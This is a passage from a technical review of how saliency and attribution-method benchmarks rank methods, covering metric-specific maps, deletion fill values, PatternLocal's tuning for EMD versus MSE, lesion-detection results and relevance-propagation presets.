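| SIM | 0.644 | 0.634 | 0.655 | 0.685 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.483 | 0.489 | 0.463 | 0.386 |

DeepGaze II beats SalGAN on all four metrics when each metric is computed on its matching map, but SalGAN wins on three of the four when the NSS map is used throughout. On CC, using the NSS map instead of the matching one lowers DeepGaze II's score by about 0.07 and SalGAN's by about 0.02. DeepGaze II's extra loss of about 0.05 exceeds its 0.04 lead with matching maps, so the order reverses. These losses, measured on real photographs, are in effect tuning penalties.

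With matching maps, all six models rank in the same order on every metric except SIM, where two of the weaker models swap places by a margin of 0.0004. The matching map generally scores best, but the oldest model, AIM, did better on NSS with the blurred map (1.522) than with the map derived for NSS (1.501). A derived map is best only if the density is correct, and blurring improved AIM's density.

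Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge conclude from these results in *Consistent Saliency Benchmarking* that the metrics differ only in how they interpret maps, not in which properties of a density they measure. Later results suggest that this is too strong. Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues built the rule into the *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark*, which they launched in 2019. If researchers submit a density, the benchmark derives a separate map for each metric, and if they submit a plain map, it scores that map as it stands. Among the densities on the benchmark's *Leaderboard MIT300*, DeepGaze MSDB comes first and DeepGaze IIE second on every metric, but the order varies lower down. UNISAL beats SalFBNet by tiny margins on AUC and KL divergence, and clearly on information gain (0.95 to 0.82), which measures how much probability a model gives to the actual fixations. SalFBNet wins on NSS (2.47 to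 2.37), CC, SIM and shuffled AUC. As in the example with 0.5 and 1.6, a perfect density would come first on every metric, but imperfect ones can swap places.

Even with the right map, the score depends on how the benchmark prepares its ground truth. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (*Raising the Ceiling*, 2026) point out that CC and KL divergence compare a model with a map estimated from a limited number of viewers, so a different estimate changes the scores and possibly the ranking. In July 2023 the benchmark's maintainers found that they had blurred the fixations of one dataset by the wrong amount, and they had to re-evaluate every model on that dataset.

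### What carries over to attribution methods

Attribution methods don't produce a probability density. Integrated Gradients gives each pixel a score, but its definition doesn't imply that a pixel scoring 0.3 has a 30 per cent chance of belonging to the mask. Dividing the scores by their total makes them sum to 1 but doesn't make them probabilities, so there is no density from which to derive one map for EMD and another for MSE.

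Even with a density, it would be difficult to find the best map for EMD. The MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark does not offer maps tuned to EMD because the optimisation problem has no analytic solution. A numerical search, like the one for SIM, might still work.

Matched tuning is only a partial counterpart to the rule. It selects the best map that a method's settings can produce, which may still be far from the best map for the metric. It also needs masks for the validation images, whereas the derivation above needs only the density and the metric. Kümmerer and colleagues derive all their maps from one unchanged density, but each LIME bandwidth gives a different linear fit. LIME tuned for EMD and LIME tuned for MSE may therefore differ in the information they carry about the model, not only in how they present it.

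For these reasons, matched tuning doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking. In the six-pixel example, matched tuning puts method A ahead on EMD and method B ahead on MSE if the haze in map P is above about 0.42.

A benchmark designer could instead copy the conversion step by using the validation images to fit a curve that turns each method's scores into mask probabilities. But in the simplest task of *XAI-TRIS*, the mask covers the same pixels in every image, so the correction for location could reproduce it without using the method's scores. A curve without a location term would avoid this problem, but the benchmark would still be scoring each method together with a correction that the method's users don't normally apply.

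Faithfulness metrics come closer to the ideal because the classifier can provide the information needed to find a good map. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a system to produce attribution maps by optimising a smooth approximation of deletion and insertion, using the classifier's responses to altered images in place of masks. But the best map for deletion or insertion also depends on the fill value.

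### Deletion on a model with two features

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that different metrics call for different maps even for linear models, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. These models have no interactions between features, so a conflict between metrics here cannot be due to the complexity of neural networks. The paper defines the deletion score as the sum of the model's outputs after each removal, where lower is better.

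Several attribution methods reduce to simple formulas on a linear model. Saliency, the plain gradient, gives feature $i$ the score $w_i$, and so does SmoothGrad, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Gradient-Input, which multiplies the gradient by the input, gives $w_i x_i$. So do Occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop in output, and Integrated Gradients with a reference input of zero. RISE averages the output over random masks that keep the feature, which adds a constant to the $w_i x_i$ scores and halves the differences between them but leaves their order unchanged.

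Take $x = (0.9, 0.4)$, $w = (1, 2)$ and $b = 0$, so that the output is $0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7$. Gradient-Input scores the features 0.9 and 0.8 and removes feature 1 first. Saliency scores them 1 and 2 and removes feature 2 first. With a fill value of zero, removing feature 1 first gives outputs of 0.8 and then 0, a total of 0.8. Removing feature 2 first gives 0.9 and then 0, a total of 0.9, so Gradient-Input has the lower and therefore better total.

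The general proof uses the same idea. The feature removed first is missing from all $d$ of the outputs in the sum, the second from $d - 1$, and the last from only one. The total is therefore lowest when features are removed in decreasing order of their contribution $w_i x_i$. Gradient-Input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and Occlusion all produce this order, so they are optimal.

Picard and colleagues then replace the zero fill with a perturbation that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each "removed" feature. The original value $x_i$ stays in place, so every order has the same starting output and only the weights matter. They conclude that Saliency and SmoothGrad are now optimal. The first step is right, but the conclusion has the wrong sign. The noise averages $+0.5$, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. The deletion score is therefore lowest when the feature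 with the *smallest* weight goes first, the opposite of Saliency's order. The two-feature model shows this:

| Treatment of a removed feature | Average outputs, feature 1 first | Average outputs, feature 2 first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | 0.8, 0 (total 0.8) | 0.9, 0 (total 0.9) | Feature 1 first |
| Add noise between 0 and 1 | 2.2, 3.2 (total 5.4) | 2.7, 3.2 (total 5.9) | Feature 1 first |
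| Add noise between −1 and 0 | 1.2, 0.2 (total 1.4) | 0.7, 0.2 (total 0.9) | Feature 2 first |

Saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal if the noise lowers the features on average, as in the last row. If the noise averages zero, every order has the same expected score. The same correction applies to the corollary for insertion.

The broader claim that the best method depends on the fill value still holds after the correction. For example, if every feature equals 1, the best order under a zero fill is from the largest weight to the smallest, and the best order under added noise between 0 and 1 is the reverse. No attribution method can be optimal for both unless all the weights are equal.

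The experiments in the same paper replace pixels with noise rather than adding noise to them, so neither proposition about added noise applies to them directly. A similar calculation covers replacement. If the fill has an average value of $c$, removing feature $i$ lowers a linear model's output by $w_i(x_i - c)$ on average, and the best order ranks features by this quantity. Suppose the model has a weight of −2 on a pixel whose value is 0, so its output is higher when the pixel is dark. With a black fill, the pixel's contribution is zero, because removing it changes nothing. With a grey fill of 0.5, its contribution is $-2 \times (0 - 0.5) = 1$, which might put it first.

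Integrated Gradients computes exactly this quantity on a linear model when its reference input is $c$. A search over reference inputs, with deletion as the tuning target, would therefore find no better choice than the fill value. Changing the fill from black to grey could then change which reference input the search selects, at least for a linear model.

### Deletion and insertion on a real network

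On a neural network, the output after each removal depends on how the remaining pixels interact, so Picard and colleagues ran experiments. They used ResNet50, a standard image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 validation images. They tried 11 fill values, including single colours such as black or the dataset's average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels from the same image, and versions of the image with scrambled spatial frequencies.

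The ranking by deletion changed markedly with the fill value, while the ranking by insertion was much more stable. Picard and colleagues argue against preferring insertion for this stability. They compare the network's internal response to each partly filled image with its response to the most similar training image, and treat a large distance as a sign that the image is unlike the training data. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from such images, while 80 per cent of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

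They attribute insertion's stable ranking to its starting point, an image that consists entirely of fill. Methods do best if they quickly restore enough pixels for the network to recognise something, which may favour the same methods whatever the fill. On this account, the stable ranking partly reflects how the network responds to unfamiliar images, and doesn't show that insertion measures faithfulness better.

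Stability also depends on the network. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, insertion rankings were somewhat less stable and deletion rankings were as unstable as before. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, a remedy from earlier work, did not remove the dependence on the fill value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy, also warns that both curves depend on the fill.

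All the attribution methods used their default settings, so the experiment does not show how much of the reordering would remain if each method were tuned for each fill value. The proofs suggest that tuning could considerably help some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, whose reference input can be adjusted.

### A fill value designed for the model

Picard and colleagues propose a new fill value that should remove information without making the image too unusual. Existing fills tend to do one at the expense of the other. The network confidently assigned a class to several images that contained only fill, even though a plain or noisy patch may look empty to a person.

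They also reject generative models that fill the deleted region with a plausible replacement. Their example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Deletion removes the snow first, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow, so the evidence the classifier relies on never disappears. They conclude that the fill should not depend on the image.

They instead compute an image that brings the activity in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer receives almost no information. To keep the image from looking like arbitrary noise, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the dataset and adjust only the phases, which control where the patterns fall. The image differs greatly from one network to another. On ResNet50, it balanced removing information with staying close to the training data better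 than the other fills did.

This fill reduces the trade-off but does not eliminate it, and the optimisation may not find the best image. Each network also needs its own fill, which makes deletion scores harder to compare between networks. Even a better balance on these two measures doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct. On a linear model, any single fill still favours the methods whose order matches $w_i(x_i - c_i)$ for that fill.

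## The direct experiment: the same methods tuned for earth mover's distance and for squared error

Gjølbye and colleagues compared attribution methods tuned once for EMD and once for MSE, using the same kind of images and the same types of network. The experiment is in an appendix to their paper, which mainly introduces a new method, PatternLocal. The appendix plots the results as curves in four figures, but its text describes only the design and not whether the tuning target changed the ranking of the methods. The text does give enough detail to work out where a reversal could have come from. The paper also gives exact numbers for a different kind of reversal, on brain scans.

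### Suppressor variables and PatternLocal

PatternLocal is meant to avoid assigning importance to suppressor variables, such as $x_2$ in the two-feature model ($x_1 = s + d$, $x_2 = d$). In a medical example from Gjølbye and colleagues, a model that detects epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region may also use a measurement from an unaffected region, because that measurement contains noise the two regions share. A map that marks both regions correctly shows what the model uses, but a doctor who reads it as a map of the disease will mistake the unaffected region for a diseased one.

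*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) points out that this problem affects even generalised additive models, which are simple models that add up one curve per feature and that many people regard as interpretable by design.

For linear models, Haufe and others had already proposed a remedy in 2014. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the two-feature model the output is $\hat s = x_1 - x_2 = s$, so if $s$ and $d$ are independent,

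$$\text{Cov}(x_1, \hat s) = \text{Var}(s), \qquad \text{Cov}(x_2, \hat s) = \text{Cov}(d, s) = 0$$

and the suppressor gets a score of zero.

PatternLocal extends this to non-linear models. It first fits a linear model around the image, as LIME does. It then takes real training images, gives more weight to those that resemble the image, and computes the linear model's output $\tilde y$ for each of them. Each pixel's score depends on how strongly the pixel varies with $\tilde y$ across these images:

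$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}_\Pi(x_j, \tilde y)}{\text{Var}_\Pi(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

The subscript $\Pi$ stands for the weighting by resemblance (the kernel), and $\lambda$ is a regularization weight. Gjølbye and colleagues use the linear model's output here instead of the true class so that the map explains the model and not the task.

The demonstration of the method uses three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The ideal model computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$, and $x_3$ is a suppressor. The gradient of this product is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$. At a point with $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 0.5$ it is $(0.5, 2, 1.5)$, so the suppressor's score is three times that of $x_1$.

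The paper derives a PatternLocal score of exactly zero for $x_3$. It states this result for any kernel that treats all directions alike, but the derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and weighting the data towards one point changes those covariances. The result is exact only in the limit of a very wide kernel. The table shows the scores at the same point for a Gaussian kernel with standard deviation $h$ and a disturbance of variance 1. Each row is scaled so that its largest score is 1.

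| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| PatternLocal, very wide kernel | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| PatternLocal, $h = 3$ | 0.33 | 1 | 0.07 |
| PatternLocal, $h = 1$ | 0.43 | 1 | 0.29 |

PatternLocal still does much better than the gradient, and in the paper's own simulation the suppressor's score is "(almost) zero". But the search also sets the kernel's width, so tuning partly determines how well the method does the job it was designed for.

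### The images

The main experiments use images from *XAI-TRIS*, at 64 × 64 pixels. Each image mixes a signal with background noise:

$$\text{image} = \alpha \times \text{signal} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{noise}$$

The signal in all three tasks consists of tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares, with slightly blurred edges. The linear task is the one described earlier, with either a T or an L in a fixed position. In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, and each can be brighter or darker than the background. The image belongs to the first class if both are bright or both are dark, and to the second if they differ. No single pixel is enough to determine the class, so a model has to use both shapes. In the rigid task, the shapes appear at random positions and in any of four orientations.

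Each task comes with two kinds of noise, white and correlated. White noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so the background is useless to the model. Gjølbye and colleagues make correlated noise by blurring white noise with a filter that has a standard deviation of 10 pixels. A background pixel then contains much the same noise as a nearby pixel of the shape, so the model can subtract one from the other. These background pixels are suppressors, and the ground-truth mask leaves them out.

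Each dataset has 40,000 images: 36,000 for training the network, 2,000 for tuning and 2,000 for the final test. Each network is either a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, or a convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans the image with small filters. All the networks in the results exceed 90 per cent accuracy on the test images.

### What the search could change

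The tuning follows the procedure described earlier, with 200 trials per run and EMD as the target. Besides PatternLocal, LIME, Integrated Gradients and GradientShap, the comparison includes five untuned methods. Saliency here means the plain gradient. DeepLift passes differences from a reference input back through the network, and Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that drops negative signals during the backward pass. Sobel and Laplace are edge-detection filters that don't use the model, so their scores show how well a method can do by finding outlines alone.

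| Method | What the search varied |
|---|---|
| PatternLocal | LIME's bandwidth, a second bandwidth for the training images (0.5 to 30), the shape of the kernel (two options), $\lambda$ (0.00001 to 100) |
| LIME | Bandwidth (0.5 to 30) |
| Integrated Gradients | Number of steps (10 to 200), integration formula (two options) |
| GradientShap | Number of samples (5 to 50), noise (0 to 0.30) |
| Saliency, DeepLift, Guided Backprop, Sobel, Laplace | Nothing |

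The number of variables is a poor guide to how much a method can gain from tuning. PatternLocal has four, but only three affect the scores in the version used for the main results. The fourth, $\lambda$, has no effect because it appears only in the denominator of $a_j$. This denominator is the same for every pixel, so changing $\lambda$ multiplies the whole map by a constant, which the authors remove by normalising each map before scoring it. With a different penalty, which they also tried, $\lambda$ can set individual pixels to zero.

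LIME has only one parameter to tune, the bandwidth $\sigma$, but it strongly affects the fit. The paper gives an altered image the weight $e^{-n^2/\sigma^2}$, where $n$ is the number of missing patches. If every pixel of an 8 × 8 image is its own patch, an average of 32 random pixels are missing, and the number typically varies between about 28 and 36. At a bandwidth of 30, an altered image with 28 missing pixels gets 1.8 times the weight of one with 36. At a bandwidth of 10, it gets 167 times the weight, so a small part of the sample dominates the fit. The right bandwidth also depends on the image size. At 64 × 64 pixels, the formula would give extreme ratios even at a bandwidth of 30, so the code presumably measures distance in some other way.

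The search left out some settings that could have mattered, such as LIME's regularization weight and the reference inputs of Integrated Gradients and DeepLift. The paper says the search may also select KernelSHAP, as a special case of LIME. But KernelSHAP gives the most weight to altered images with very few or nearly all patches present, and no bandwidth in LIME's formula produces that pattern.

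Gjølbye and colleagues did not include the division of an image into features in the search. They ran LIME and PatternLocal on single pixels, on superpixels and on a low-rank approximation, which describes each image by a small number of components. In the example maps, LIME improved markedly with the low-rank approximation and got worse with superpixels, while PatternLocal changed little except in the rigid task with correlated noise. Readers comparing results for tuned LIME should therefore also check which features it used.

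### Results with every method tuned for EMD

With the MLP and single pixels as features, PatternLocal clearly beat all the other methods in most versions of the XOR and rigid tasks. The exception was the rigid task with correlated noise, where it beat the other attribution methods by a wide margin but did no better than the Sobel and Laplace edge filters, and sometimes did worse. The edge filters had also done well when Clark and colleagues tested them. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute the filters' success to the shapes' straight outlines, which are easy for an edge filter to find.

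Another experiment varied the noise in the XOR task from purely white to purely correlated, with the signal's weight held at 0.2. As the share of correlated noise rose, every method except PatternLocal got worse, and the gap between PatternLocal and LIME widened. The paper describes the same pattern for EMD, IME and MSE, which is some evidence that PatternLocal's advantage over LIME doesn't depend on the scoring metric when suppressors are common. The experiment doesn't test the effect of the tuning target, because the paper describes only one set of tuned methods here.

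### The same methods tuned for MSE

For the comparison of tuning targets, Gjølbye and colleagues generated a smaller dataset of 10,000 images at 8 × 8 pixels. They trained an MLP and a CNN, tuned the methods for each network once for EMD and once for MSE, and scored all the results on three metrics across a range of signal strengths. For each network, the design looks like this:

| | Scored on EMD | Scored on MSE | Scored on IME |
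|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for EMD | Matched | Mismatched | Mismatched |
| Tuned for MSE | Mismatched | Matched | Mismatched |

This is the right design for measuring tuning penalties. Each method's penalty on EMD is the difference between its two entries in the EMD column, and the MSE column works the same way. The IME column can show whether the ranking of methods depends on the tuning target, but not how far either ranking is from the one that tuning for IME would give.

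The paper gives no numbers for the penalties or the rankings, and its text doesn't say whether tuning for MSE changes the ranking. Any claim about this would have to rest on the curves. The main text mentions the experiment only in passing, as one of several "ablation studies" (experiments that change one part of a set-up at a time).

The search spaces limit which pairs of methods could reverse order. Ten pairs have a fixed order because neither method has settings. Another eleven involve Integrated Gradients or GradientShap but neither LIME nor PatternLocal, and these would probably change only slightly, except perhaps where the noise in GradientShap matters. The remaining 15 pairs include LIME, PatternLocal or both. They are also the most important pairs for the paper's central claim, that PatternLocal improves on LIME and the other methods.

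The five methods without settings also serve as a check on the experiment. For a given network and metric, their curves should be identical under both targets, because they have no settings to tune. If the curves differed, something other than the tuning must have changed, such as the trained network.

### How the maps were scaled for MSE

According to the paper, each method produces a map normalised to the range from −1 to 1. Presumably this means dividing each map by its largest absolute score. With a mask of zeros and ones, this corresponds to the first of the four conventions compared earlier, in which an uninformative map does badly.

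The paper uses absolute values in its definitions of EMD and IME but doesn't define MSE, so it is unclear how MSE handles negative scores. Suppose a map gives a score of −0.8 to a pixel inside the mask. If the code takes the absolute value first, the squared error is $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$. If it doesn't, the error is $(-0.8 - 1)^2 = 3.24$, which is worse than the error of 1 for a score of 0.

This could easily matter in the XOR task, where half the shapes are darker than the background and a method may well give some informative pixels negative scores. Without absolute values, a search that minimises MSE would favour settings that shrink or avoid negative scores, whereas the sign would not affect a search that minimises EMD. The two searches could then choose different settings for a reason unrelated to distance. Before interpreting a difference between the targets, anyone who repeats the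 experiment should check whether the code takes absolute values.

### A reversal on brain scans

The paper's other benchmark looks more like real medical data. It uses slices from brain scans of healthy adults, reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, with three to five artificial lesions in each. A CNN has to distinguish compact lesions from irregular ones. Compactness is $4\pi A/p^2$, where $A$ is the lesion's area and $p$ its perimeter. A circle scores 1 and a square about 0.79. Lesions of 0.8 or more count as compact and those of 0.4 or less as irregular. The mask consists of all the lesion pixels, and the test set has 2,500 images.

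LIME and PatternLocal worked with superpixels here, while the other methods scored single pixels. Gjølbye and colleagues evaluated the complete maps first, then only the parts of each map that scored above 0.9. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | EMD, full map | EMD, above 0.9 | IME, full map | IME, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
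| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Laplace | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Sobel | 0.137 | 0.276 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |
| Saliency | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.933 | 0.804 |
| DeepLift | 0.103 | 0.171 | 0.897 | 0.569 |
| GradientShap | 0.102 | 0.158 | 0.898 | 0.554 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.124 | 0.167 | 0.933 | 0.803 |

On the full maps, PatternLocal is eighth of nine on both metrics, behind even the edge filters. With the threshold, it rises to first on EMD, and Integrated Gradients drops from first to third. On IME, Integrated Gradients stays first and PatternLocal rises only to sixth. The changes in EMD are far too large to be sampling error. With the threshold, PatternLocal leads GradientShap by 0.056, and the standard error of its score is about 0.001 (a standard deviation of 0.065 over 2,500 images).

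The paper describes no second search, so the thresholded maps apparently come from the same settings, chosen for the EMD of the full map, and the reversal did not come from retuning. The thresholded columns therefore report results on a target the methods were not tuned for. LIME might have done better than 0.196, and PatternLocal might also have improved, if the search had scored only the part of the map above 0.9.

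Gjølbye and colleagues argue that applying the threshold gives the more realistic assessment. A superpixel method gives some importance to every segment of the image, and the many small scores add up to a large error, even though a person looking at the map would ignore them. Practitioners often look only at the most important segments. In these images, an average of 2.5 superpixels scored above the threshold with PatternLocal and 4.5 with LIME.

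This is a reasonable argument for using some threshold, but the paper reports results only for 0.9. Given such a large reversal, PatternLocal must overtake each of its rivals on EMD at some threshold between none and 0.9, and it would help to know whether these crossovers lie near 0.2 or near 0.8. The appendix acknowledges PatternLocal's poor results on the full maps, but the paper's conclusion says that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. On the brain scans, it does so in only one of the four columns.

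### Why Integrated Gradients got better and worse at once

The threshold improved the IME of Integrated Gradients from 0.894 to 0.538 and worsened its EMD from 0.101 to 0.166. Both can happen because a map can place all its importance inside the mask and still distribute it badly between lesions. For example, in a row of 20 pixels with one-pixel lesions at positions 5 and 15, one map might put all its importance on position 5. Its IME is 0 because nothing lies outside the mask, but half the importance has to move 10 pixels to the other lesion, for an average transport distance of 5 pixels. A second map might put half its importance on position 3 and half on position 17. Its IME is 1 because it misses both lesions, but each half has to move only 2 pixels, so the average transport distance is 2 pixels.

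A threshold of 0.9 can turn a diffuse map into one concentrated in a single lesion. The full map from Integrated Gradients spreads some importance over much of the image, so there is usually some near each lesion. Only a few pixels may remain above 0.9, and if they all lie in one lesion, the distance from them to the other lesions adds to the EMD.

The spread of the IME scores fits this account. For Integrated Gradients above the threshold, the standard deviation between images is 0.428, close to the maximum of about 0.50 for scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.538. The maximum would occur if every image scored either 0 or 1, so many of the images must score close to one or the other. Gjølbye and colleagues likewise conclude that the strongest attributions of the gradient-based methods are in the right place only about half the time.

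PatternLocal's IME of 0.827, by contrast, is due at least in part to its use of superpixels. A superpixel that contains a lesion usually contains healthy tissue as well, and all of its pixels get the same score, so even a perfect choice of superpixels could not bring the IME to zero. If every superpixel that PatternLocal selected contained part of a lesion, an IME of 0.827 would mean that lesions filled about 17 per cent of the selected area. Methods that score single pixels could in principle reach zero, so the differences in IME reflect segment size as well as the quality of the methods.

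The hospital engineer who worries about false alarms could use the thresholded table to justify choosing either PatternLocal or Integrated Gradients. PatternLocal's selected regions are closer to the lesions overall and more consistent across patients. Integrated Gradients puts a larger share of its strongest scores on lesions, but it misses them completely in many patients.

### Whether tuning made the comparison fair

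Gjølbye and colleagues say that they tuned the methods "to ensure a fair evaluation". They don't explain why tuning makes the evaluation fairer, but the main reason can be seen in the LIME calculation above. A default bandwidth that suits one image size can make LIME almost useless at another, so a benchmark that used a badly chosen default would measure the default rather than the method. Giving every method 200 trials also prevents the authors from tuning their own method much more carefully than its rivals.

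The methods do not benefit equally from the same number of trials. Five of the nine cannot use them at all, and Integrated Gradients gains little because its reference input stays fixed. PatternLocal, the paper's proposed method, has the largest search space, and its variables change the map substantially. The comparison of tuning targets does not include default settings, so it cannot show how much of PatternLocal's lead comes from the method rather than the search.

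The search also relies on masks of the relevant features, which aren't available when explaining a real prediction. The scores therefore show how well each method can do when its settings are chosen using the correct answer. This favours methods that are sensitive to their settings over methods that work equally well without any. The final version of the paper adds a test on recordings of brain activity from people imagining movements, and Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal's explanations there were physiologically plausible. These recordings come without masks, so the settings can't be tuned for low EMD.

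Holding out test images does not fully solve this problem. In the linear and XOR tasks, the shapes never move, so every validation and test image has the same mask. A search could find settings that happen to suit these shapes in these positions, and the test images would not reveal it. PatternLocal may benefit from the fixed positions more than most methods, because it compares the same pixel across many training images, which works best when the informative pixels stay in the same place. The authors acknowledge that the method assumes some alignment between images. The rigid task is the better test in this respect, and the results there were good for white noise but mixed for correlated noise.

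The experiment is also limited because all three scoring metrics compare a map with a mask. PatternLocal is designed to give suppressors low scores, and the mask leaves them out, so the method and the benchmark use the same definition of a correct map. The authors consider PatternLocal faithful to the model because it starts from a linear fit to the model's output. LIME might outperform it on a deletion test, which counts suppressors among the features a map should include. Since EMD and MSE were the only tuning targets, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a faithfulness metric replaced MSE.

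### Small images and wide bands

The comparison of tuning targets used images with 64 pixels, whereas the main experiments used 4,096. The paper doesn't explain the change, but computing time is a likely reason.

EMD and MSE can disagree more on larger images. On an 8 × 8 image, the longest possible distance is $7\sqrt2 \approx 9.9$ pixels, so EMD penalizes the worst misplacement about ten times as much as a one-pixel error. On a 64 × 64 image, the ratio is about 89. MSE penalizes both errors equally at either size. A ranking that is the same under both metrics at 8 × 8 might therefore differ between them at 64 × 64.

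The noise may differ as well. The paper reports using the same procedure for the small images but doesn't give the width of the filters. If the standard deviation was still 10 pixels, the correlated noise would be almost uniform across an image only 8 pixels wide. Nearly any background pixel would then work as a suppressor, and the network would have far more choice of which ones to use than in the larger images.

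The shaded bands in the figures show one standard deviation across the test images, which describes how much a method's score varies from image to image. Two methods' bands can overlap even when one method is consistently better. If one method scores 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18 on three images and another scores 0.11, 0.15 and 0.19, the bands overlap almost entirely, but the first method does better on every image. The authors note that the standard error in their main figure is too small to be visible. To judge whether an order is reliable, a reader would need the average difference between two methods on the same images and the standard error of that difference.

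Even that would leave out two sources of variation, the training of the network and the random search. The authors fixed the random seeds so that others can reproduce their numbers exactly, and they describe no repetitions with other seeds. A retrained network might rely on different suppressor pixels, and a second run of the search might settle on another bandwidth with almost the same EMD but a different MSE. If two methods swapped places between the EMD and MSE figures, the cause could be either the change in target or randomness in the search. Repeating each search several times with the same target would show how much the search results vary by chance.

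## Experiments that vary a method's settings and watch several metrics

The direct experiment used only metrics that compare a map with a mask. Other researchers have varied the settings of attribution methods and scored the maps on a wider range of metrics, including faithfulness. Most either tuned a single method or reported only how much the scores changed. Their results therefore provide more evidence about tuning penalties than about rankings, although one set of published scores contains a ranking reversal.

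### Relevance propagation in 2,592 configurations

Pahde and colleagues searched over gamma values for the gamma rule of layer-wise relevance propagation on VGG-13, an image classifier with ten convolutional layers followed by a few fully connected ones. They divided the layers into four groups: the first three convolutional layers, the next four, the last three, and the classifier head, which turns the detected patterns into class scores. All the layers in a group shared one gamma, which could be 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10. They ran each of the $6^4 = 1{,}296$ combinations on both the original network and a restructured copy, for a total of 2,592 runs.

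The restructuring, called canonization, removes batch normalization layers. These layers rescale the output of a neighbouring layer and can be merged into it without changing the network's output. The maps can still change, because relevance propagation works layer by layer. Suppose two neurons contribute +1 and −3 to a sum, and a batch normalization layer multiplies the result, −2, by −1 to give 2. With a very large gamma, only positive contributions receive relevance, so in the original network the first neuron gets all of it. After merging, the contributions are −1 and +3, so the second neuron gets all of it.

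Pahde and colleagues scored the maps on photographs from ImageNet with metrics of five kinds.

| Property | What the metric measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Drop in the class score as blur replaces regions, most important first | Higher |
| Localization | Share of importance, or of the top-scoring pixels, inside a box around the object | Higher |
| Complexity | How few pixels hold most of the importance | Higher |
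| Robustness | Change in the map after a small change to the image | Lower |
| Randomization | Similarity to the map for another class, picked at random | Lower |

Different layers mattered for different metrics. Robustness depended mainly on gamma in the first three layers and not at all on the other groups. Randomization depended mostly on the classifier head. For faithfulness, the best gamma in the early layers changed considerably with the restructuring. Pahde and colleagues found that faithfulness, localization and complexity each had a different best configuration, and that these configurations produced visibly different maps.

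A high gamma in the early layers appeared to improve the scores on all the metrics, which Pahde and colleagues attribute to less noisy maps. Tuning to any one of these metrics would therefore probably get the early layers about right, and the choice of metric would matter mainly for the later layers.

It is harder to tell how much a configuration tuned to one metric loses on the other. With 1,296 candidates, two metrics can easily have different winners even if each winner does almost as well on the other metric. The tuning penalty would measure this loss, but the results appear as curves, each averaged over all the settings of the other three groups. These averages can show which group of layers matters, but not the faithfulness score of the configuration that localizes best. The search also covers only one method, so it cannot show whether two methods would swap ranks under a different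 metric.

### A reversal in the scores of preset rules

A second experiment in the same paper can show this, although the paper uses it only to study the restructuring. The experiment scores three presets of propagation rules on four networks. In the earlier example, two neurons contributed +3 and −1 to an upper neuron with relevance 2. The first preset, Excitation Backprop, passes relevance only to neurons with positive contributions, so the two neurons would get 2 and 0. The second, alpha2-beta1, doubles the positive share and subtracts the negative share in the convolutional layers, which gives 4 and −2. The third, epsilon-plus, treats convolutional layers as Excitation Backprop does but counts both signs equally in the fully connected layers.

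Pahde and colleagues list Excitation Backprop as a separate method, which leaves relevance propagation with one setting that has two values, alpha2-beta1 and epsilon-plus. A reader can tune this setting from the published table by picking the value that scores higher on either of the two localization metrics. Mass accuracy is the share of importance inside the bounding box, and rank accuracy is the share of the top-scoring pixels inside it. The table below gives rank accuracy on the restructured networks.

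| Network | Excitation Backprop | Relevance propagation tuned for rank accuracy | Relevance propagation tuned for mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

On ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, relevance propagation beats Excitation Backprop when tuned on the evaluation metric and loses to it when tuned on mass accuracy. Tuning on mass accuracy lowers its score by 0.03 on both networks, which is more than its leads of 0.01 and 0.02. On EfficientNet-B0, tuning on either metric selects epsilon-plus, so the score doesn't drop. These margins are small, and the search space is tiny. Excitation Backprop is also mathematically a special case of relevance propagation, so this could equally be described as a comparison between settings of a single method. But even though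 the two tuning metrics are closely related and use the same boxes, they lead to different presets on three of the four networks.

Metrics that measure less closely related properties can disagree by much more. On the restructured VGG-16, someone choosing among all three presets for robustness would pick Excitation Backprop. Its randomization score is 1.00, which means the map for one class looks the same as the map for another, while Epsilon-plus scores 0.54. A user who wants to know why the network chose one class over another would get little help from the more robust maps.

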